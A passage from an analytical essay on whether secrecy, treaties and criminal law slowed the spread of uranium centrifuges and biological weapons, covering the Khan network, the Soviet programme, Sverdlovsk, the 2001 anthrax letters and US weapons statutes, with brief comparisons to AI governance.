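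Union Carbide also estimated how long different kinds of country, starting from nothing, would need to build a plant that could supply uranium for a weapon. It revised the estimates in 1964. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) gives both sets. The table shows the estimates in years.

| Kind of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
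|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | about 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | about 6.5 | about 9 | about 7 |
| Little industry | Egypt, Pakistan | about 8, with foreign help | not possible alone | about 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The difference between the last two columns is an official contractor's estimate of how long American secrecy would delay a country, which was three years for an industrial country and two for an intermediate one. Nobody had tested these numbers, and the Commission's own experience suggests that some of them were too high. Kemp found that a Union Carbide team of no more than fifteen people, starting from Zippe's results, had a working cascade within fifteen months. But the team could draw on American industry, an advantage no one in Egypt or Pakistan had.

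American secrecy would achieve nothing if the Europeans kept publishing, so the Commission and the State Department tried to persuade them to stop. Some American officials expected this to go badly. Arthur Hartman, of the State Department's European bureau, warned that secret nuclear work in West Germany would look like a bomb programme, which the country had promised by treaty not to have. He also thought German companies might suspect a plot to protect American fuel sales and defy both governments.

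In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London, and was surprised to find the Germans receptive. The British had already classified their own research, but doubted that secrecy could do much because so much had been published. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, noted that the Germans had published even their work on cascades. He thought that any restriction might depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody had published.

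The talks soon leaked to *Nucleonics Week*, a trade newsletter. A West German diplomat remarked that if this was what Americans called classification, his government might be better off without it. In October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran the story on their front pages, and readers around the world learned that there was a cheaper way to make a bomb. Two days later the West German government confirmed its decision to classify the work, and the Dutch government followed early in 1961. Officials came to call this informal, unwritten arrangement a gentlemen's agreement. The United States later tried to formalize it, but the Germans refused.

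John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a congressional committee that an advanced country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges whenever it chose, and that controlling the secret might be almost impossible. He still thought control was "worth trying". He also joked that a group of Chicago gangsters might develop centrifuges, though no private group is known to have tried.

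The agreement covered only new developments, because nobody could withdraw what was already in libraries. A Commission task force that backed the policy around January 1967 conceded that a country might still make significant progress from unclassified work.

### What secrecy did to private companies in America

General Electric and Dow Chemical both wanted to develop centrifuges without classification. McCone told Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, about this and said he thought controls would prevent the spread of centrifuges only for a while. His long-term idea was to sell so much cheap American reactor fuel that other countries would have no commercial reason to enrich uranium themselves.

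The Commission went ahead and kept the centrifuge field very small. Burr gives both 495 and 600 as the number of people who had held a clearance for centrifuge information by the end of 1966, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. In 1965 the Commission's next chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the White House that it had also restricted private industry's access to its latest centrifuge data. Later, when the Commission discussed terms on which private enrichers might use its technology, officials described a royalty of 3 per cent of the enrichers' revenues, according to its minutes.

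Wellerstein notes that the important advances had come from people outside the United States, yet the rules restricted Americans most, since they could not work on centrifuges without a clearance. He probably overstates how free the Europeans were, because the German and Dutch governments imposed their own secrecy within months. But those governments still wanted a commercial product. With Britain they formed Urenco, a consortium that built centrifuge plants on an industrial scale, while the United States was still running a diffusion plant in 2008. Secrecy only partly explains why the United States kept using diffusion. It had already paid for three enormous diffusion plants, and Breakthrough Journal gives more weight to the American decision to stop taking on foreign customers, who then built their own centrifuge plants.

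KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, shows in more detail how the law on Restricted Data could affect a private developer. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had long advised the Commission, worked there from 1968 to 1974, according to UC San Diego Library's *Keith A. Brueckner Papers*. He thought lasers could squeeze small pellets of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fused, which might one day generate electricity. Weapons designers had explored related physics. In an oral history held by the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalls going to the Commission's headquarters to tell its director of classification what the company was seeing.

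The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (July 1970) listed both experiments and theoretical calculations on compressing material with lasers as Secret Restricted Data. In another paper (November 1970), the commission observed that scientists outside its programme seemed to be pursuing the same lines of research as its weapons designers, and so were entering classified areas even without government money.

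KMS applied for patents and needed the Commission's approval to carry on, which it received. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported that in May 1974 the company announced it had seen what it believed were neutrons from fusion. The law did not shut KMS down, but it made the company dependent on an agency whose own laboratories were working on the same idea, and it limited what the company could tell investors, customers and other scientists. The government did not decide to release significant parts of its own laser-fusion research until December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

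Unlike an ordinary outsider, Brueckner had done classified work for the Commission and knew whom to ask. A physicist without a clearance could have made the same calculations without knowing they were secret, and it is hard to see how a law can deter someone who doesn't know it applies to him.

### Khan's theft and the network he built

The European agreement failed in the mid-1970s through one contractor's employee, Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for FDO, a Dutch company that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. Nuclear Engineering International dates his access to classified centrifuge designs to 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device. He copied blueprints and took them home to Pakistan.

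Pakistan needed more than the blueprints to build centrifuges. Its industry was too weak to develop them without extensive foreign help, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). Khan therefore used his European contacts to buy parts, materials and machine tools, many of which had ordinary civilian uses. The United States and its allies tried to slow him down, but the National Security Archive describes the effort as half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first. Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Union Carbide had estimated in 1964 that a country with weak industry would need about nine years if it had foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work. Khan obtained rough equivalents of all three by theft and purchase, and Pakistan took about nine years.

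Khan then turned his buying operation into a selling one. Iran became a customer in 1987 and later received two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design and help with centrifuges, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap. North Korea also received components, although much less is known about that trade.

Libya placed the biggest order. It bought 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, then another 200, and then asked for 10,000 of a more advanced type. Each had roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Khan's associates arranged for workshops in several countries to make them, and many of the manufacturers did not know what they were making. Most of the goods were shipped through the free-trade zone in Dubai. Some suppliers were in countries such as Malaysia, which had capable factories and little experience with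 nuclear controls. Others were in Turkey and South Africa, which belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments that is supposed to prevent such sales.

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s but had only a partial picture, and when American officials complained, Pakistan denied everything. Khan ran the programme that made the country's bomb material and was a national hero, so his government was reluctant to investigate him. The breakthrough came in October 2003, when American and British intelligence had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya. Inspectors found centrifuge parts from Malaysia but missed others from Turkey on the same ship. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. It also handed over drawings of a nuclear warhead, reportedly in bags from a Pakistani clothes shop.

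Few people faced serious punishment. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because officials had not served the summons properly. Pakistan arrested him in February 2004, and after he confessed it gave him a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest, which a Pakistani court ended in 2009. By mid-2006 Pakistan had prosecuted none of the other Pakistanis it had detained, and foreign investigators still could not interview Khan. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended sentence. Three members of a Swiss family, the Tinners, who had also been informants for the CIA, admitted their part in 2012 under a deal that sent none of them back to prison.

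The law was a weak deterrent here mainly because offenders were hard to punish, not because of the length of prison sentences. The most important offender lived under a government that needed him. His suppliers could say, often truthfully, that they had sold ordinary industrial goods. Intelligence agencies held some of the best evidence and did not want to produce it in court.

### Did the controls make any difference?

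Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes the strongest case that secrecy and controls no longer stop the spread of uranium enrichment. He argues that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, once-secret British and American studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, gives the sample as 21 programmes, which is compatible with twenty countries if one had two programmes.

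Accounts of his main result differ slightly. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states succeeded without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, which is a different test. On either count, most of the programmes succeeded without a supplier like Khan.

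These countries succeeded in making centrifuges, but many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Some were also rich industrial states that export controls were never likely to stop. For countries with weak industry, the evidence favours Kemp's critics. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that Iran and Libya would have been severely hindered without Khan's network. Iraq began a centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to help. By January 1991 it had built and tested a machine.

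Kemp could answer that these governments bought because somebody was selling, and that their purchases are weak evidence of what they could have made themselves. He also thinks Iran might have done better with the simpler Soviet type of centrifuge than with the complicated European design Khan sold it. This argument is plausible for Iran, which had plenty of engineers, but less convincing for Libya, where Kemp himself thinks the state's institutions held the work back.

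Access to technology alone does not easily explain how long programmes took. Iran received its first blueprints in 1987 but did not test a complete cascade until April 2006, nearly nineteen years later. Part of the delay was political, since Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 while it negotiated with European governments. But by then it had already had the blueprints for sixteen years, far longer than the fifteen months that fifteen Americans had once needed.

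The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers another explanation in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He observed that successful bomb programmes launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen, although the technology was older and better known. He blames management, because many of the later attempts took place in states where the ruler's favour mattered more than professional rules. Leaders there set impossible deadlines, promoted loyal people over able ones and frightened scientists into hiding failures, so the programmes stalled no matter how much equipment the states bought.

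Hymans's argument fits Libya well, and it fits Iraq before the Germans arrived. Pakistan is a harder case, because its politics were disorderly and Khan still succeeded. Hymans's figures also cannot rule out the influence of controls, which became much stricter over the same decades. A badly run programme will make more mistakes if it must make all its parts than if it can buy them. Kemp accepted this point when he told MIT News that technology barriers can aggravate a state's internal weaknesses. He does not want governments to abolish the barriers, and he thinks they also still restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

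Kemp and Hymans both allow that few countries may have the bomb simply because most governments with centrifuges have not wanted one. Kemp thinks many are satisfied with knowing that they could build a weapon, and that they value good relations with countries such as the United States more than an arsenal. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members see a shared benefit in avoiding an arms race with their neighbours. If they are right, the small number of nuclear states does not prove that the enrichment controls worked.

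### Why the barrier wore down

The basic centrifuge has hardly changed since 1960, but the countries that might build one have become much more capable. In the 1950s, building one required the best machine tools of the day. Those tools later became ordinary, and more people learned to use them. By Kemp's account, the technical barrier had faded away during the 1970s and 1980s, while the secrecy agreement was still in force. By 2003 a factory in Malaysia could make centrifuge parts to order. Researchers who spoke to MIT News also found signs that North Korea's weapons programme, once heavily reliant on foreign technology, was becoming more independent.

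The same drift affects export lists. They cover equipment above a set level of performance, and as ordinary goods improve, buyers can make do with something just below the limit. Much of the equipment that Libya bought for its centrifuge workshop was not necessarily on the control lists. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by agreeing that its members should be able to block any item, listed or not, that might be going to a weapons programme. A month earlier the UN Security Council had required every state to adopt export controls and make it a crime to help private groups obtain such weapons. These rules depend less on how rare a machine is than on knowing who is buying it and why, which takes good intelligence and officials willing to act on it.

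A barrier that depends on a technology being hard to build therefore works only for a limited time. The same worry applies to AI wherever the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. The delay can still be useful, and Kemp advises using it to address the reasons governments want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbours and the prestige the weapons bring.

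## Did bans and state control stop biological weapons work?

The 1972 ban on biological weapons did not stop the largest programme any country has run. The Soviet Union approved a huge expansion while it was negotiating the treaty, hid the work for almost two decades and killed dozens of its citizens in an accident. But few other states tried to develop biological weapons, and those that did got poor results, partly because they had to hide their work.

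Governments have less to guard in biology than in uranium enrichment. Most dangerous pathogens occur in nature, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines. Controls therefore depend heavily on judging what a laboratory is for, and the main technical obstacle to making a weapon is the skill it requires.

### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The armed forces gave up little. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons, note that almost thirty years of work had not produced a weapon that suited military needs. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the plants.

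Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep them, and to destroy any they have. Zanders (2025), in *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control*, counts 189 member states.

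The treaty defines a biological weapon by its purpose. It bans pathogens and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, along with equipment for using them in war. Hymans, the political scientist who studied failing nuclear programmes, complains in a review in Eden and colleagues that a weapon's legal status therefore depends on whether its owner's lawyers can find another reason for having it. He accepts that this may be unavoidable. A ban on particular organisms would have obstructed medicine and would not have covered new ones.

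A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1995 governments tried to negotiate a system of inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Why Moscow expanded as Washington stopped

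The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated, and some Defence Ministry officials saw no need for it now that the country had a strong nuclear force.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) credits the programme's revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering, and presenting it as a weapon was a good way to get money. General Yefim Smirnov ran the biological weapons programme and wanted to keep it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubters that the Americans had lied about stopping and had moved their work into companies and universities. Much of this is inference because the records of the decision are still secret.

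American agencies had been spreading that story themselves. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

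Leitenberg and Zilinskas published the standard history of the Soviet programme in 2012. They suggest that the false stories may have led Moscow to expand its work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later told Congress that, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, he did not think the deception had influenced the decision to break the treaty. Both could be true, because a government already set on cheating could still have made more anthrax in response to a false report. He also found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the old American programme. The Pentagon had carelessly published some of that programme's technical details.

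At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion. Because the treaty was about to make the work illegal, the Soviet government classified it more highly than nuclear weapons, and only a few people on the General Staff knew of it. Zilinskas concludes that many of the bodies that normally judged new weapons had no say. By forcing the programme into deeper secrecy, the treaty unintentionally excluded officials who might have asked whether the weapons were worth having.

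### Biopreparat and the size of the programme

A secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the new research. A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the scientists a plausible public purpose. Some of their work really was civilian.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the 2012 history, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. That is about half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, and the Soviet programme ran in secret for far longer.

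Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet programme but badly underestimated its scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first defector from Biopreparat described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had thought. Biological weapons facilities are harder to recognise than enrichment plants because a laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines.

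### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Local doctors recognised the disease after about a week, during an autopsy, apparently without help from the laboratory.

The authorities said people had caught anthrax from infected meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials repeated the story about meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to America to present it. Anthrax occurs in livestock in that region, and some Western scientists found the account plausible. One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American programme.

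Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team interviewed survivors and relatives and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. Farm animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. The team published these findings in 1994. By then, the tissue samples had also shown that the victims had breathed in the spores. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, had already said in 1992, as Russia's president, that the military was responsible.

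Military control failed to keep people safe here more plainly than it did at Hanford, where the plant's managers at least measured what they released. The government took thirteen years to admit the cause, and foreign scientists who knew the disease well could not determine it until they could visit the city and talk to the families.

### Defectors and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to close the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it again as many as fifteen times.

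Soviet documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the illegal biological weapons programme while he was denying its existence to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. The Politburo had discussed it since November 1986. One proposal was to destroy the stocks and keep everything else, but the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Leitenberg also found that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, who therefore could not rely on what the programme's managers told them.

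Yeltsin had no more success in controlling the programme. Under American pressure, he admitted in early 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their jobs. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official later known as Ken Alibek, defected that year and gave the West many more details. In September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to saying that the programme had been purely defensive.

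The civilian side turned out better. American and European governments paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and gained access to them in return. Leitenberg reports that almost no weapons work spread from the Soviet programme to other countries. That is a success if the goal is to keep a technology with few actors, though it owed more to foreign money in the 1990s than to Soviet security. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, so nobody outside Russia could tell whether the programme had ended.

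### Did hiding the work damage it?

If *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the loss of scientific quality may be the treaty's main achievement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches biodefence at George Mason University and, with a colleague, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. She argues that the hardest part of making a biological weapon is acquiring the tacit knowledge to handle living organisms, which change and react to conditions that nobody can fully measure. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to acquire because it separates the people who could teach one another.

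The Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes Vector, a Soviet laboratory set up in the 1970s. Experienced weapons scientists from another site trained its staff, who included some of the country's best virologists, but the staff still needed about five years to learn the work. American scientists, who had started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

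Compartmentalisation made it harder for scientists to teach one another. They often could not tell colleagues elsewhere how they had solved a problem, and those who were stuck did not know who else was in the programme. The Soviet Union scattered its sites over great distances, the KGB had people in every facility, and some staff faked results, so good work at one laboratory did not spread to the others.

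Secrecy also influenced hiring, because a government that fears spies and defectors promotes people it trusts. Iraq began its biological programme with some capable scientists but replaced many of them with party loyalists. The programme's scientists were often experts in other fields, such as cancer, and knew little about the organisms they had to work with. In South Africa's programme, a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the director.

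The Soviet results partly support her argument. The programme began about twenty years before the American one, yet she judges that the two had reached a similar level by the 1960s. After 1972 it received enormous sums for genetic engineering, but its stocks in 1990 still contained only conventional strains. Leitenberg found no evidence for claims that it had put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles, and its other delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

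But the programme achieved a great deal. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents with delivery systems, and at least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons within a year of an order. Most of Europe was within range, so the programme was a serious threat even though it was run inefficiently.

In Eden and colleagues, Hymans's main objection to Ouagrham-Gormley's book is that it is unclear about what counts as success. A battlefield weapon has to work predictably and spare the army that uses it, but a weapon for killing civilians does not. He points out that the Sverdlovsk leak happened years before the Soviet military had an anthrax weapon it considered finished, yet it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident involving a product still in development, and that she counts only a tested system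 able to cause mass casualties as a success. Her definition is reasonable for judging a weapons programme, but Hymans has the better argument if the concern is public safety.

Hymans also asks how such a badly organised programme accomplished anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because its scientists could avoid interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein. Ouagrham-Gormley credits a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. She adds that freedom from interference does not guarantee progress, since the director of South Africa's programme had plenty of freedom and used the programme's money for himself. Hymans counters that the South African programme achieved its aim of supplying poisons for assassinations.

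In 1995 Iraq admitted to UN inspectors, who had been in the country for four years, that before the 1991 war it had filled about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. Ouagrham-Gormley says that Iraq never had a working weapon, and many specialists doubt that the warheads and bombs would have spread the agents well. Still, a small programme staffed by loyalists had filled them without being detected.

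It is hard to say how much of the damage came from secrecy itself. The Soviet Union also had central planning, shortages and political interference in biology going back to Stalin, and Iraq had a violent dictator. The American programme was legal and well staffed, yet the armed forces were still dissatisfied with it, which suggests that some of the trouble lay in the weapons themselves. The evidence therefore doesn't justify giving the treaty all the credit. Most likely, hiding made a difficult job slower and more expensive, and a rich and determined state could afford it.

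### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then the investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory for decades and had advised the FBI early in the case. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone, though no court had tested the evidence.

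For the genetic part of the case, the FBI tested more than a thousand anthrax samples from laboratories for a few rare mutations it had found in the anthrax in the letters. The results pointed to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work and agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used for research, and that the genetic findings were consistent with the flask as the source. But it found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed and said the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the sender had needed.

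The committee did not examine the rest of the case, which included Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his emails, so its report doesn't settle whether he was guilty. The broader point about insiders doesn't depend entirely on his guilt, because only a limited number of laboratories held the Ames strain, and the sender probably had access to one or knew someone who did.

An insider at such a laboratory already has what Ouagrham-Gormley says outsiders lack, including the organism, the equipment and years of practice. Restricting dangerous pathogens to a few licensed places reduces the number of people who could misuse them, but each of those people is more capable than almost anyone outside. The Army's checks were also poor. A panel of psychiatrists reported in 2011 that Ivins's history of mental illness should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that officials had missed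 repeated warning signs.

After the attacks, Congress tightened the rules on select agents, which improved the checks on each employee. The government also spent tens of billions of dollars on defence against biological terrorism, and many more laboratories began working with dangerous pathogens, so there were more employees to check.

### Which states are under suspicion now?

The US State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in the biological section of its annual arms control report. Its firmest published language is about North Korea, which it says has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the department dates the country's capabilities to at least the 1960s.

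The report's claims about China are more cautious. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report says the Chinese military continued research in 2024 on organisms and toxins with potential military uses, and is using AI in the work. Such research may be legal, since the treaty allows defensive work. The report also raises concerns about research in Russia and Iran. The department has said in several earlier editions that Russia maintains an offensive programme.

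These judgements come from one government, which publishes little of the evidence behind them. They may understate or overstate other countries' programmes, since American intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet programme in the 1980s and, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, described Iraqi biological weapons that did not exist.

Russia has also made accusations. Since 2022 it has claimed that the United States paid for weapons research at laboratories in Ukraine, which the Ukrainian government denies. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such research, and that November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that Moscow is still pressing the claim. It cites material that Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released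 in June 2026 about some 40 American-supported laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Public health laboratories study pathogens as part of their normal work, so the existence of these laboratories is not evidence of weapons research.

A permanent inspectorate could have visited those laboratories and reported what it found. Member states set up a working group on strengthening the Convention in 2022, and its seven topics include compliance and verification. CBW Events (2026) listed the group's ninth session for 17 to 21 August 2026.

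## Do licences and prison sentences stop private builders?

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, so each member needs its own criminal law to reach private people. The United States passed one in 1990, fifteen years after the treaty took effect, though it had banned private atomic weapons since 1946. Few private groups have been capable of seriously testing such laws. The closest case was in Japan, where a rich cult worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years with little trouble from the police. Its biological work failed because the cult was bad at it. Its chemical weapons killed people, though fear of the police probably made the last attack smaller. Criminal law seems to deter suppliers, companies and skilled staff more than the people who most want to do the forbidden work.

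### What US law forbids

Nobody can get a licence to build an atomic weapon privately. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains the Atomic Energy Act, makes it a crime for any person, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making, acquiring or possessing such a weapon. The only exception covers the government's own weapons work. Reactors and plants that make nuclear material need only a licence.

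The biological weapons law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, follows the treaty and depends on purpose. It punishes anyone who develops, acquires or keeps a biological agent for use as a weapon, or who helps a foreign state or organisation do so.

Purpose is hard to prove, and Congress later added offences that require less evidence of it. Since 2001 it has been a crime to possess a pathogen of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification. Since 2002 it has been a crime to hold a select agent without registering, and prosecutors don't have to show what the holder meant to do with it. The U.S. Code also bars some people from having select agents at all, including convicted felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people who have been committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors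 of terrorism.

| Conduct | Prison sentence | Present rule dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in developing or making an atomic weapon | 25 years to life; at least 30 if the offender uses or threatens to use it; life if someone dies | 2004 |
| Owning or running a reactor or nuclear-material plant without a licence | Up to 10 years; up to life if meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 1969 |
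| Helping a terrorist power's programme for weapons of mass destruction | Up to 20 years | 2004 |
| Developing or keeping a biological agent as a weapon | Any term up to life | 1990, extended to attempts and threats in 1996 |
| Possessing a pathogen without peaceful justification | Up to 10 years | 2001 |
| Possessing a select agent as a barred person | Up to 10 years | 2001 |
| Holding a select agent unregistered, or passing one to an unregistered person | Up to 5 years | 2002 |
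| Making or possessing smallpox virus | 25 years to life | 2004 |

The U.S. Code's *Chapter 39—Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) sets the 20-year sentence for helping terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism that the US government has designated. One proposal would also apply this sentence to AI developers. The ban on atomic weapons has no such limit, so an American who joined a friendly country's bomb programme without permission would break it too.

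According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, a private person who built an atomic weapon before 1969 faced at most five years in prison, unless he meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress raised the maximum to ten years in 1969 and set the 25-year minimum, the heaviest nuclear penalty, only in 2004. No private builder is known to have appeared under any of these penalties, so the length of the sentence probably hasn't mattered much.

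The select agent rules are also looser for the government than for everyone else. The ban on barred persons does not apply to authorised government activity, and the smallpox ban exempts anyone working under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government storage room near Washington. In 2015 the Army learned that one of its laboratories in Utah had been sending out live anthrax by mistake, and eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. Neither discovery led to criminal charges, though a private company would surely have been treated more harshly for the same mistakes.

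None of these laws was written for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys powers the US government could use without new legislation and lists the Atomic Energy Act, the biological weapons law and the select agent programme among the less promising.

### What every other state has promised to do

A national law is of limited use if the same work is legal in another country. In April 2004, two months after Pakistan pardoned Khan, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* ordered all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding.

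The 1540 Committee (2025), which monitors the resolution for the Council, reported in October 2025 that 185 states had described their laws to it at least once and eight had not. A letter is enough for a state to be counted among the 185, and many states have reported only a few times. The committee had received 539 reports by August 2025, or about three per reporting state in two decades. Only two states sent anything new in its latest reporting period. Thirty-nine have filed a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution.

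Figures on enforcement are scarcer and less encouraging. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that six of the eleven ASEAN states in South-East Asia have passed export control laws. A factory in that region made many of the centrifuge parts for Khan's Libyan order. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a contact point, but Council members complained of uneven capacity and of unfilled posts in the committee's group of experts. The United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a press account of a Council session in August 2025, mentions 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. The committee approved its first technical guide to export controls only in 2025, and its next full review is due before December 2027.

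### How a criminal ban is supposed to work

People usually expect prison sentences to work by deterrence. A would-be builder weighs what he hopes to gain against the chance of prison, and gives up. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Someone working quietly in a rented building may reasonably expect not to be caught. The threat of prison also does little to deter a person who expects the world to end or plans to die in the attack, though it is more likely to deter his landlord, his accountant and a technician who is there for the wages.

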